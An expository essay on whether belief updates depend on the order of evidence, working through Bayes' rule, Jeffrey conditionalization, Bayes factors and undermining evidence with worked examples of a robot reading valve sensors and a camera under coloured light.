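# Order-dependence in how AI agents combine noisy or misleading evidence

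## What it means for belief to depend on the order of evidence

An agent is anything that forms beliefs from evidence and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, or a program that reads other programs' output. Its beliefs are order-dependent if receiving the same evidence in a different order can lead to a different final belief. Order-independence is formally called commutativity, as in arithmetic, where 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3. Only some methods of updating beliefs are commutative, and lacking this property is not always a flaw.

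### A valve and two sensors

Suppose a maintenance robot has to work out whether a valve is closed, and starts with a 50% probability that it is. One sensor then reports "closed", which it does 80% of the time when the valve is closed and 20% of the time when the valve is open, so the report favours "closed" by 4 to 1. Another sensor reports "open", which it does 25% of the time when the valve is closed and 75% of the time when the valve is open, so that report favours "open" by 3 to 1.

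Bayes' rule gives the revised probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, with P(H | E) standing for the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

If the "closed" report comes first, the robot's belief rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The "open" report then lowers it from 80% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or 57%. If the "open" report comes first, the belief drops to 25%, and the "closed" report then raises it to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), the same 57%.

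| Order of reports | Start | After one report | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed", then "open" | 50% | 80% | 57% |
| "Open", then "closed" | 50% | 25% | 57% |

The agreement is easier to see in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a diagnostic test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The robot computes 1 × 4 × 1/3 in one order and 1 × 1/3 × 4 in the other. Both give odds of 4 to 3, a probability of 4/7.

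Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On a base-2 log-odds scale, measured in bits, the "closed" report adds 2 bits and the "open" report subtracts about 1.58, for a total of +0.42. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives an example in which either Andrew or Betty is coming to collect a traveller from the airport. The odds start even, and three observations change the log-odds for Betty by −1, +2 and +1 bits. The total is +2 bits, or a probability of 80%. In that order, the traveller's probability for Betty goes from 33% to 67% to 80%. In reverse order, it goes from 67% to 89% to 80%, so after the second observation the traveller is more confident than the full evidence warrants.

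A report's likelihood ratio is the same wherever the report falls, but its effect in percentage points changes with the order. The "closed" report raises the robot's probability by 30 points if it arrives first and 32 if it arrives second, while the "open" report lowers it by 25 points if it arrives first and 23 if it arrives second. The final belief is the same in either order.

That last claim assumes that the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one gives no further information about the other. The joint likelihood ratio of several results is then the product of the separate ratios, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* writes it for a series of experiments. The assumption can easily fail. *Knowledge from multiple experiences* (Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2022) notes that it is less plausible for one thermometer used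 twice than for two different thermometers.

Suppose the robot's second sensor is replaced by a relay that passes on the first sensor's reading but reverses it two times in nine. On its own, a relayed "closed" favours "closed" by 2 to 1, but it adds no information if the robot already has the sensor's reading. When both reports say "closed", they multiply the odds by 4 and then 1 if the sensor comes first, or by 2 and then 2 if the relay comes first. Together they favour "closed" by 4 to 1 in either order. So order-independence does not require conditional independence, provided the agent weighs each report in light of those it already has. A robot that simply multiplied 4 by 2 would reach 89% instead of the correct 80%, whichever report came first.

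### What can depend on the order

In the valve case, the order of the evidence affects the intermediate belief, which is either 80% or 25%, but not the final belief. Any agent that takes in conflicting evidence piece by piece will hold different intermediate beliefs when the order changes, and this is not a defect in how it updates.

Order can still matter a lot, because agents act before all the evidence is in. Suppose the robot starts a pump as soon as it is at least 75% sure that the valve is closed. In one order it starts the pump after a single report, and in the other it never does. Or suppose it stops checking sensors once it is at least 75% sure either way. Then it ends at 80% or at 25%, depending on which sensor it checked first. The updating is still correct, but the two runs use different evidence, since each leaves out a report that the other used. Sequential analysis, the branch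 of statistics that studies when to stop collecting data, has to account for this.

The order can itself be evidence. Suppose a sensor gives ten readings of a valve, seven "closed" and three "open". If the sensor's errors are random and the valve never moves, only the count matters. But if the three "open" readings all came at the end, the sensor may have begun to fail or someone may have opened the valve, and an agent that only counted the readings would miss these possibilities.

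The order of the readings can matter a lot in a slightly changed version of the valve case. Suppose the valve has a one-in-ten chance of changing position between the two readings, and the robot is estimating its current position. If the readings are "closed" and then "open", the robot's belief that the valve is closed is 80% after the first reading, drops to 74% before the second because the valve may have moved, and then drops to 49%. If the readings are "open" and then "closed", that belief rises from 25% to 30% between readings, and then to 63%. Both final figures are correct, because the older reading describes a valve that may since have moved and so counts for less.

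### Arrival order and event order

The moving valve shows why any agent on a network needs to distinguish event order from arrival order. Event order is the order in which the reported things happened, and arrival order is the order in which the reports reach the agent. Suppose the sensors read "closed" at 09:00 and "open" at 09:01, but the first reading is delayed and arrives after the second. If the reports carry time stamps, the robot can put them back into event order and reach 49%. If it mistakes arrival order for event order, it reaches 63%, a difference caused only by the delay.

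Order-independence is most plausible as a requirement about arrival order. When events happened is part of the content of the evidence, and a belief about a changing world should respond to it. Arrival order can also carry information, since a late report may be a sign of a failing link, but the agent can then weigh the delay as further evidence.

Goldstein and Hawthorne set the complication aside by stipulating that the temperature never changes and that the agent knows this. In their example, the agent repeatedly feels the water in a bowl. They can then state Commutativity simply: if two series contain exactly the same appearances up to some time, in any order, the agent knows the same things at that time in both.

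### Noisy and misleading observations

An observation is noisy if it differs from the true value by random error. Evidence is misleading if the agent really received it but it raises the probability of something false. Noise is a property of the source, and an engineer can measure it in advance. For example, one of the valve sensors is wrong one time in five, and the other one time in four. Whether a particular report is misleading depends on what is actually true. In the original valve case, exactly one of the two reports is misleading, because they point in opposite directions and the valve is either open or closed. Both sensors are working to specification, and the robot cannot be certain which report is misleading.

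Evidence can be noisy or misleading without being both. A thermometer that shows 52 degrees when the water is at 50 is noisy, but its reading still supports the true claim that the water is below 60. When a valve is open but the pump is off, a gauge that correctly shows no flow in the pipe may mislead by raising the probability that the valve is closed.

Suppose the valve is closed. If the misleading report comes first, the robot's probability that the valve is closed is 25% after that report and 57% after both. If the accurate report comes first, the probability is 80% and then 57%. Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish the two histories once both reports are in, which seems harmless for a probability.

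### Probability, acceptance and knowledge

So far "belief" has meant a degree of probability, which philosophers call a credence. On the usual account, an agent that learns something for certain drops every possibility the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the credences that result, though it can when the evidence is uncertain, such as a half-legible display.

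People also speak of belief as all-or-nothing, where one accepts that the valve is closed, rejects it, or suspends judgement. Whether a credence is high enough for acceptance matters for order-dependence, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports that many Bayesians consider the question secondary or better left alone. Suppose a robot accepts any conclusion whose probability reaches 75%. If it waits for both reports before deciding, it accepts nothing in either order, because 57% is too low. If it instead accepts the first conclusion that qualifies and never reconsiders, it accepts "closed" in one order and "open" in the other, even though its probabilities were correct at every step.

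Knowledge depends on the facts as well as the evidence. An agent cannot know that the valve is closed if it is open. Goldstein and Hawthorne model what an agent knows through its epistemic possibilities, the ways the world might be that its knowledge does not rule out. On their account, a possibility stays open unless the evidence makes it significantly less probable than the way things actually are. Two agents with identical readings can therefore know different things if the readings fit the facts of one agent's situation but not the other's.

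It is harder to settle whether knowledge should be order-independent than whether credence should be, because order-independence affects whether misleading evidence can take knowledge away. Many philosophers think it can. According to *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking* (Nagel 2019), examples of misleading evidence are often used to show that it can rationally undermine even the most securely based judgement, but some philosophers reply that a person may still know something after it has become unreasonable for them to believe it.

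### The intuitive case for order-independence

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg gives the example of a detective who finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and hears testimony about her alibi. The detective should end up with the same guarded suspicion whichever comes first. As in the valve example, one piece of evidence counts for the conclusion and the other against it, and there is no reason for their order to matter once both are in.

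The argument behind the example is that what it is reasonable to believe depends on one's total evidence, and rearranging the evidence does not change the total, so the order makes no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. The first premise is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayes' theorem calls evidence proportionism, the view that a rational believer's confidence in a hypothesis matches the overall balance of reasons for and against it. Gardiner (2013), in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, calls the conclusion widely held and very plausible, and thinks that denying it would be radical.

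Gardiner uses the principle to test a popular view about disagreement, on which someone who meets an equally reliable person with a different opinion should move halfway towards it. Anna gives 50% to the claim that a cinema is showing a certain film. She meets Beccy, who gives it 10%, and moves to 30%. Then she meets Claire, who gives it 90%, and moves to 60%. If she had met Claire first, she would have moved to 70% and then to 40%. Each meeting halves the weight of all earlier opinions, so the last person she meets has the most influence. Anna can avoid this by averaging all three opinions at once, which gives 50% in any order. But she must then remember whom she has consulted, what they thought, and what she thought before she asked anyone. Gardiner doubts that this resembles how people form opinions.

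The principle allows agents with the same evidence to disagree if they started with different levels of confidence. A robot that started at 20% on the valve would end at 25% after the two reports, in either order. Anyone who rejects the principle, however, must also give up the uniqueness thesis, as Gardiner points out. This thesis holds that a body of evidence makes at most one level of confidence in a given claim rational. It is controversial, so having to give it up is not a decisive objection, but the critic still has to explain why the order should make the difference.

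The more promising objection is to the premise that rearranging evidence leaves the total unchanged. The failing sensor and the moving valve show that a sequence can contain information that an unordered list of its members lacks. Gardiner allows another exception, in which early evidence affects how the agent should interpret later evidence, so that the reverse order might properly lead to a different result. This doesn't happen in Anna's case, but it could happen to the robot if one of the reports it received were about the reliability of its own sensors.

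## When probability updates commute and when they do not

If an agent learns propositions for certain, the order in which it learns them provably makes no difference to its final probabilities. But much real evidence is less definite. A robot that glimpses a valve through steam may become more confident that the valve is closed without learning any proposition for certain, and the best-known rule for such cases can give different results depending on the order of the updates.

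### Propositions learned for certain

Suppose an agent with probabilities P learns A. Conditioning on A gives each hypothesis H a new probability:

P_A(H) = P(H & A) / P(A)

If the agent then learns B, it conditions these new probabilities on B:

P_A(H | B) = P_A(H & B) / P_A(B) = [P(H & A & B) / P(A)] / [P(A & B) / P(A)] = P(H & A & B) / P(A & B)

Updating on A and then on B gives a hypothesis H the probability [P(H & A & B) / P(A)] / [P(A & B) / P(A)]. The P(A) terms cancel, leaving P(H & A & B) / P(A & B), which is symmetric in A and B, so learning B first gives the same answer. The proof requires P(A & B) to be above zero, but A and B need not be independent. The same holds for any number of propositions, because learning each one rules out the possibilities inconsistent with it, and the same possibilities remain whatever the order.

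*The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (2018), a computer-science paper on rival update rules, contains a more general version in which a piece of evidence can give each possibility a number between 0 and 1 instead of keeping it or striking it out. Updating multiplies the probability of each possibility by its number and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The first valve sensor's "closed" report, for example, gives 0.8 to "closed" and 0.2 to "open". These updates also commute, because multiplication does. Only the ratio between a report's numbers affects the result, so 0.4 and 0.1 would have the same effect as 0.8 and 0.2.

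The proof assumes that A and B mean the same thing whenever the agent learns them. "The valve is closed now" expresses different propositions at 09:00 and 09:01. "Ignore the previous report" cancels a different report if it arrives at a different point. "The robot is currently more than 75% confident" may be true in one order and false in the other. In each case the agent learns different propositions in the two orders, so these examples don't contradict the proof. Replacing "now" with a time and "the previous report" with a report number usually keeps the meaning the same in both orders.

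### Evidence that only shifts a probability

Suppose the robot sees the valve handle through steam, and its probability that the valve is closed rises from 50% to 80%. The robot has no proposition to condition on, because it isn't certain that the valve is closed and may be unable to describe exactly what the blurred handle looked like.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditionalization or probability kinematics. Its input is a new probability for some proposition E, and it works out what the agent's other probabilities should become. Writing P⁺ for the new probabilities:

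P⁺(H) = P⁺(E) × P(H | E) + P⁺(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Let H be the claim that the pipe beyond the valve is dry. H has a probability of 90% if the valve is closed and 20% if it is open. Before the glimpse, the probability of H is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. After the glimpse, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%.

The general rule uses a partition, a set of propositions E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true. The agent assigns each of these cells a new probability, and then:

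P⁺(H) = P⁺(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + … + P⁺(Eₙ) × P(H | Eₙ)

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets a probability of 1.

The rule is justified only if the experience doesn't change the probabilities conditional on each cell. This rigidity condition requires that P⁺(H | Eᵢ) = P(H | Eᵢ) for every H and every cell whose new probability is above zero. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) includes a theorem that the formula and the rigidity condition are equivalent. If the possibilities can be listed one by one, both are also equivalent to requiring that the probabilities of all possibilities within a cell be multiplied by the same factor. The glimpse can move probability from "open" to "closed", but it must leave the relative probabilities of the different ways for the valve to be closed unchanged.

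Rigidity would fail if the camera also caught water dripping from the pipe, because the robot should then no longer give a dry pipe a 90% chance even if the valve is closed. It would need a finer partition. According to *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, Jeffrey suggested that when an experience bears on several propositions at once, the partition should contain every combination of them. The robot would then assign new probabilities to "closed and dry", "closed and wet", "open and dry" and "open and wet". But if the partition is so fine that each possibility has its own cell, any new set of probabilities satisfies the formula, so the rule no longer restricts anything.

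Jeffrey's rule also doesn't determine how confident a glimpse should make the robot. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* therefore divides learning from experience into two stages. First the experience changes a few probabilities directly, and then the rule adjusts the rest. A proof that the second stage commutes doesn't establish that the first does.

### How Jeffrey's rule fails to commute

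Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability for E, the claim that the valve is closed, and gets two inputs, "set E to 80%" and "set E to 40%". In that order, its probability for E ends at 40% and its probability for a dry pipe ends at 48%. In the reverse order, they end at 80% and 76%.

When two inputs concern the same partition, the earlier one has no effect on the final result. In this example, both inputs leave the probabilities conditional on "closed" and "open" unchanged (rigidity), and the later input replaces the probabilities of "closed" and "open" themselves.

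*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022), a machine-learning paper, also uses contradictory inputs about one variable to show that Jeffrey's rule does not generally commute. It mentions a possible remedy of mixing the two inputs and applying the mixture in a single step. An equal mixture of 80% and 40% would put the robot at 60%, whichever glimpse came first. Like Anna's averaging of everyone's opinions at once, this requires the agent to keep the earlier input until the later one arrives.

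Order can also matter when the inputs concern different partitions. Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, takes an example from Jeffrey with four possibilities, which can stand for the states of a valve and a pump:

| | Pump on | Pump off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Valve open | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

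One input sets "valve closed" to 50%, and the other sets "pump on" to 50%. If the valve input comes first, it lowers "pump on" to 45.2%, because a closed valve makes it less likely that the pump is on. The pump input then restores "pump on" to 50%, which lowers "valve closed" to 48.9%. If the pump input comes first, it changes nothing, since "pump on" is already at 50%. The valve input then leaves "valve closed" at 50% and "pump on" at 45.2%.

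According to Wagner, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that inputs of this kind commute if and only if updating the original probabilities on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other partition's cells unchanged. They called this condition Jeffrey independence. It holds if the valve and the pump are independent to begin with, because updating on the valve then doesn't change any probability for the pump. It fails in the example because the valve input lowers the probability of "pump on" from 50% to 45.2%.

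The same problem arises in systems that rank possibilities by how surprising they would be instead of assigning exact probabilities. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* adapts Jeffrey's rule to such rankings, for inputs that fix how strongly the agent should believe a claim "all things considered". The paper notes that the order of two such inputs may matter if the claims depend on each other.

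### Describing the evidence by its Bayes factor

The problem is that these probabilities are "all things considered." If the robot is 80% confident after one glimpse and 40% confident after a second, the 40% reflects both glimpses and everything the robot believed before them. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Reversing the order of the evidence requires a description of what each glimpse contributes by itself.

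Hartry Field provided one in 1978, and Wagner later developed it. It describes an input by its Bayes factor, the ratio of the new odds to the old odds:

Bayes factor for E = [P⁺(E) / P⁺(not-E)] / [P(E) / P(not-E)]

When the update comes from conditioning on a proposition, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. For example, the valve sensor that favoured "closed" by 4 to 1 contributed a Bayes factor of 4. But a Bayes factor can also describe the effect of a glimpse that the agent cannot put into words.

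Moving from 50% to 80% raises the odds that the valve is closed from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. If the robot then moves to 40%, the odds fall from 4 to 2/3, a factor of 1/6. But if it moves to 40% directly from 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 2/3, a factor of 2/3. So "set to 40%" implies much stronger evidence against a closed valve when it comes after the move to 80% than when it comes first.

| Inputs | Start | After one input | After both |
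|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 80%, then set to 40% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Set to 40%, then set to 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Factor 4, then factor 2/3 | 50% | 80% | 73% |
| Factor 2/3, then factor 4 | 50% | 40% | 73% |
| Factor 4, then factor 1/6 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Factor 1/6, then factor 4 | 50% | 14% | 40% |

With fixed factors of 4 and 2/3, the robot ends at odds of 8 to 3, or about 73%, in either order. With fixed factors of 4 and 1/6, it ends at 40% in either order. Which pair is right depends on how strong the second glimpse was. We can work out that strength from the instruction "set to 40%" only if we also know the probability the robot started from.

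The ratio of new to old probability can't replace the Bayes factor, as Jeffrey had hoped it could, because a given ratio limits what the old probability can have been. A move from 50% to 80% multiplies the probability by 1.6, and the same multiplication would take a robot already at 80% to 128%. Odds have no upper limit, so any positive Bayes factor can apply to any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Wagner shows the same error in the valve and pump example, where Jeffrey's method gives intermediate probabilities that add up to slightly more than 1. Jeffrey later proposed rescaling them, which restores order-independence. The Bayes factors are then the same in both orders, but the ratios of new to old probability no longer are.

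### Wagner's theorem

Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that the worry about order came from representing identical learning by identical final probabilities instead of identical Bayes factors. The theorem behind this claim concerns two finite partitions, E₁, …, Eₙ and F₁, …, Fₘ, and an agent that gives every possible event a probability above zero. The agent can update by Jeffrey's rule along two paths:

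- From p to q on the E partition, and then from q to r on the F partition.
- From p to q′ on the F partition, and then from q′ to r′ on the E partition.

When a partition has more than two cells, each Bayes factor compares two of them. Let Bᵢ be the factor by which the odds of Eᵢ against E₁ change in the step from p to q, and B′ᵢ the factor for the step from q′ to r′. Similarly, let bⱼ be the factor by which the odds of Fⱼ against F₁ change from q to r, and b′ⱼ the factor from p to q′.

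The theorem says that if B′ᵢ = Bᵢ for every i and b′ⱼ = bⱼ for every j, then r′ = r. The converse also holds, so that r′ = r only if all these factors match, provided the starting probabilities meet two regularity conditions:

- For any two E cells, some F cell has a positive probability of occurring together with each of them.
- For any two F cells, some E cell has a positive probability of occurring together with each of them.

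It is easy to see why matching factors are enough. The two steps of the first path combine into a single formula for the final probability of any event A:

r(A) = Σ Bᵢ bⱼ p(A & Eᵢ & Fⱼ) / Σ Bᵢ bⱼ p(Eᵢ & Fⱼ)

Both sums run over all pairs of cells. The second path gives the same formula with B′ᵢ and b′ⱼ in place of Bᵢ and bⱼ, and the order of multiplication does not matter.

In the valve and pump example, the valve input multiplies the odds of "closed" by 7/3 when it comes first, and the pump input then multiplies the odds of "on" by 23/19. To reverse the order properly, the agent should first apply the factor of 23/19 to the original probabilities, which raises "pump on" from 50% to 54.8% and lowers "valve closed" to 29.0%. The factor of 7/3 then raises "valve closed" to 48.9% and returns "pump on" to 50%, the same figures as in the original order.

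The regularity conditions hold for the valve and pump because every combination of their states has a positive probability. They fail when both inputs concern the same partition, since the valve cannot be both closed and open. In that case, matching factors still guarantee the same result in either order, but they are no longer necessary for it. For example, the separate factors for the sensor and its unreliable relay depend on which comes first, but their combined factor does not.

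### Lange's defence of Jeffrey's rule

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that the order-dependence of Jeffrey's rule is not a defect. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, summarises the argument as follows. Reversing the inputs does not reverse the experiences behind them. If the same information should have the same effect in any order, the way to test this is to reverse the experiences, which the supposed counterexamples don't do.

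A robot that goes from 50% to 80% to 40% has had a fairly clear glimpse of a closed valve, with a Bayes factor of 4, and then a clearer glimpse of an open one, with a factor of 1/6. A robot that goes from 50% to 40% to 80% has had a faint glimpse of an open valve, with a factor of 2/3, and then a clear glimpse of a closed one, with a factor of 6. Neither glimpse in the first history occurs in the second, so the robots unsurprisingly end up with different beliefs.

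Cassell replies that Lange's defence of Jeffrey's rule does not work in general, because if Lange is right, the rule's inputs differ from those of ordinary conditioning in a way that is itself a defect. On this argument, the rule is defective either because its inputs don't commute or because the inputs that do commute are the wrong kind.

The contrast with ordinary conditioning gives this reply some force. "The sensor reported 'closed' at 09:00" is the same information whatever the robot believed beforehand, whereas the evidence conveyed by "set to 40%" depends on the robot's earlier probability. It counts against a closed valve if the robot was at 80% and in favour of one if the robot was at 20%. Lange's argument preserves the order-independence of the experiences, but it also implies that the numbers fed into the rule do not identify those experiences.

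Bayes factors remove part of this difficulty, since a factor of 2/3 counts against the valve being closed whatever the prior probability. The agent still has to work out what factor to assign to a glimpse. An engineer can measure a camera's error rates in advance and calculate a factor for each kind of image. A person glancing through steam has no measured error rates, and how strongly the glance should count may depend on what the person believes about the light. Jonathan Weisberg uses that kind of dependence to construct a separate dilemma for updating rules.

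Another option is to turn the experience into a proposition. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of ordinary conditioning if learning can change which propositions an agent considers, or if the agent can condition on propositions outside the set whose probabilities it updates. A robot could then condition on the fact that its camera recorded a certain image at a certain time, and the simple proof for propositions learned with certainty would apply. The robot would need to know how probable that image was if the valve was closed and if it was open, which is the same information it needs to calculate a Bayes factor.

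### Garber's repeated glances

Field took his factors to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, so the same stimulus would always multiply the odds by the same factor. In 1980 Daniel Garber objected that repeating a stimulus would then drive belief towards certainty. Suppose a dim glance at the valve favours "closed" by a factor of 1.5. If the robot starts out 50% confident that the valve is closed, its confidence rises to 60% after one glance, 69% after two, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Ten glances at the same blurred handle should not make the robot nearly certain if nothing changes between them.

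The objection is sound against Field's interpretation, but it does not affect the mathematics. Wagner's theorem assumes that the factors are the same in both orders, not that the same stimulus always produces the same factor. Wagner argues that Field's analysis does not need the physical interpretation, and regrets that Garber's counterexample led philosophers to ignore the rest of it. On Wagner's view, a Bayes factor represents what the agent learns, so the first glance at the handle may have a factor of 1.5, while the second has a factor of about 1 because it adds almost nothing.

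This reply shifts the dispute to what counts as learning the same thing. *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Petersen, 2008) describes Wagner's answer, the uniformity rule. It says that if two people learn the same thing, their odds must change by the same Bayes factors, even if they started with different beliefs. If one robot at 50% and another at 20% both learn something with a Bayes factor of 4, they should move to 80% and 50%. If "learning the same thing" means having the same Bayes factors, the rule is true by definition and can't be used to decide whether a robot learns as much from a second glance as from the first. If it means receiving the same stimulus, Garber's case is a counterexample.

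Conditional independence helps determine how much a second glance should change the robot's estimate. If each glance has its own random error, the errors tend to cancel out, and the robot is right to multiply by 1.5 every time. If the same patch of steam blurs every glance in the same way, the robot can predict the later glances from the first, so their factors are 1. Most real cases fall in between. As with the relay, the robot has to weigh each glance in light of the earlier ones, or it will count the same evidence twice.

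Jeffrey's original inputs avoid this mistake in Garber's case. A robot that sets its belief to 60% after every glance stays at 60%, which is correct if the glances are copies of each other. Mixing the inputs also gives 60%. But if two cameras with independent errors each favour "closed" by a factor of 1.5, the robot should reach 69%. Setting the belief to 60% twice gives the same wrong answer in either order, because it discards the second camera's contribution.

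## Learning that a source was unreliable, before or after hearing it

Suppose a robot's camera reports that an object is red, and the robot later learns that the lamp above the object was giving off red light. The robot should lose some or all of the confidence it gained from the report. If it had known about the lamp beforehand, it should have gained little confidence from the report. The robot should end up with the same belief in either order, but it will not if it applies Jeffrey's rule in the most obvious way.

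### Undermining evidence and confirmational holism

Undermining evidence suggests that a source was unreliable, rather than that its report was false. If a camera reports that an object is red, a second camera that reports a green object contradicts it. Learning that the object was under a red lamp undermines the first camera's report without contradicting it, because a red lamp shines on red and green objects alike. The information about the lamp matters only to an agent that has relied on the camera.

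Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, describes a man on his way home who doesn't know what colour his daughter's new bike is. He also doesn't know whether a colleague was joking about spiking his coffee with a drug that distorts colour vision. Before he sees the bike, the two questions are unrelated. Once he has seen it and it looks green, evidence that the colleague wasn't joking should make him less sure that it is green. If he instead learned that the drug made his colour vision unusually accurate, he should become more sure.

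Confirmational holism is the view that what an experience supports depends on the agent's background beliefs. For example, a robot that receives the report "red" should treat it as evidence about the object if it believes the lamp is white, but as evidence about the lamp if it already knows the object is green.

### A model of colour, lighting and report

Let R be the claim that the object is red, L the claim that the lighting is red, and C the claim that the camera reports "red". Suppose R has a probability of 50%, L has a probability of 20%, and the lighting is white if it isn't red. Suppose also that the object's colour and the lighting are independent. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, ensures this in a similar case by using a coin toss to decide the colour and a die roll to decide the lighting.

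Under white light, the camera reports "red" for 90% of red objects and 10% of other objects. Under red light, it reports "red" for everything. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of each combination:

| Colour | Lighting | Camera reports "red" | Camera reports "not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | 36% | 4% |
| Red | Red | 10% | 0% |
| Not red | White | 4% | 36% |
| Not red | Red | 10% | 0% |
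| Total | | 60% | 40% |

If the robot learns C and then L, ordinary conditioning gives:

P(R | C) = (0.36 + 0.10) / 0.60 = 77%

P(R | C & L) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 50%

If the agent first learns that the light is red, its belief that the object is red stays at 50%, because the object's colour and the lighting are independent. The camera's report of "red" then doesn't change that belief, because under red light the camera would report "red" whatever the object's colour.

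| Order | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report "red", then red lighting | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| Red lighting, then report "red" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The report also raises the probability of red lighting from 20% to 33%, since everything looks red under a red lamp. Colour and lighting were independent before the report, but now evidence for a red object counts against a red lamp, and vice versa, because either could explain the report. Statisticians call this explaining away. If the robot had already known that the object wasn't red, the report would have raised the probability of red lighting to 0.10 / 0.14, or 71%.

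### Weisberg's dilemma

In this model, the robot learns for certain what its camera reported. The difficulty arises when an experience, like the glimpse through steam, directly changes a belief about the world. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey conditionalization can satisfy both confirmational holism and commutativity.

The argument centers on an agent that sees the object and then learns about the lighting. Let P₀ be its initial probabilities, P₁ its probabilities after it sees the object, and P₂ its probabilities after it also learns L.

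1. Colour and lighting start out independent: P₀(L | R) = P₀(L | not-R) = P₀(L).
2. The experience raises the probability of R, and the agent applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition {R, not-R}.
3. The rule is rigid, so it leaves probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged: P₁(L | R) = P₀(L | R) and P₁(L | not-R) = P₀(L | not-R).
4. By steps 1 and 3, both of these equal P₀(L). So P₁(L) = P₁(R) × P₀(L) + P₁(not-R) × P₀(L) = P₀(L), and colour and lighting are still independent.
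5. Independence runs both ways, so P₁(R | L) = P₁(R).
6. The agent learns L and conditions on it: P₂(R) = P₁(R | L) = P₁(R).
7. But L is undermining evidence, so P₂(R) should be lower than P₁(R).

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. If the experience raised the robot's confidence from 50% to 77%, it stays at 77% after the robot learns that the lamp was red. Miller points out that, for the same reason, the robot can't become more confident on learning that the camera was exceptionally accurate.

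A holist might let the agent's background beliefs determine the input to the rule. A robot that already knows about the red lamp would then correctly leave R at 50% when it sees the object. But a robot that learns about the lamp only after seeing the object would end at 77%, so the final belief would depend on the order in which the robot gets the evidence.

The robot could instead give the experience the same strength in both orders. The move from 50% to 77% has a Bayes factor of 23/7, or about 3.3. If the robot always applies this factor, it ends at 77% in either order. But then it trusts the camera just as much when it already knew that the lamp was red, which violates holism.

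| Method | Final belief in "red" if the experience comes first | If the lighting comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule on colour, with the input adjusted for known lighting | 77% | 50% |
| Jeffrey's rule on colour, with a fixed Bayes factor | 77% | 77% |
| Conditioning on the camera's report | 50% | 50% |

An agent that conditioned on R itself would do even worse, because its probability for R would rise to 100% and no later conditioning could lower it.

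### Updating on the right partition

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which the rigidity condition fails. It fails in the camera model. Before the report, the probability of red lighting is 20% whether or not the object is red. Afterwards, it is 0.10 / 0.46, or 22%, if the object is red, and 71% if it isn't, because an object that looks red without being red is probably under a red lamp. Step 3 therefore imposes a condition the robot's probabilities should not meet.

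The remedy is to use a partition that includes the lighting. After the report, the four combinations of colour and lighting should have these probabilities:

| | White lighting | Red lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Object red | 60% | 17% |
| Object not red | 7% | 17% |

If the robot uses these figures as the input to Jeffrey's rule and later learns L, only the right-hand column remains. The two cells in that column are equal, so its belief in R falls to 50%. The rule is still rigid, but it now preserves the probability of other claims given each combination of colour and lighting, and it no longer keeps colour and lighting independent.

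Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, explains what goes wrong with the coarser partition. In his example, Sophia gives a 10% probability to a sock being red. She raises this to 90% after looking at the sock, then learns that the lighting makes all socks look red. Jeffrey's rule assumes that its input describes everything relevant that happened to her. If the input is only "red: 90%", then for all she believes, her confidence could have risen because of testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so learning about the lighting gives her no reason to lower it. We expect her to lower it only because we know that she looked at the sock, which the model leaves out.

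The same is true of a robot whose memory contains "red: 77%" and nothing about where the figure came from. Huber offers two ways to supply the missing information. Sophia can condition on the claim that the sock appears red, just as the robot conditioned on its camera's report, or she can use a partition that includes the lighting.

I think these replies succeed against the claim that conditioning can't accommodate undermining evidence.

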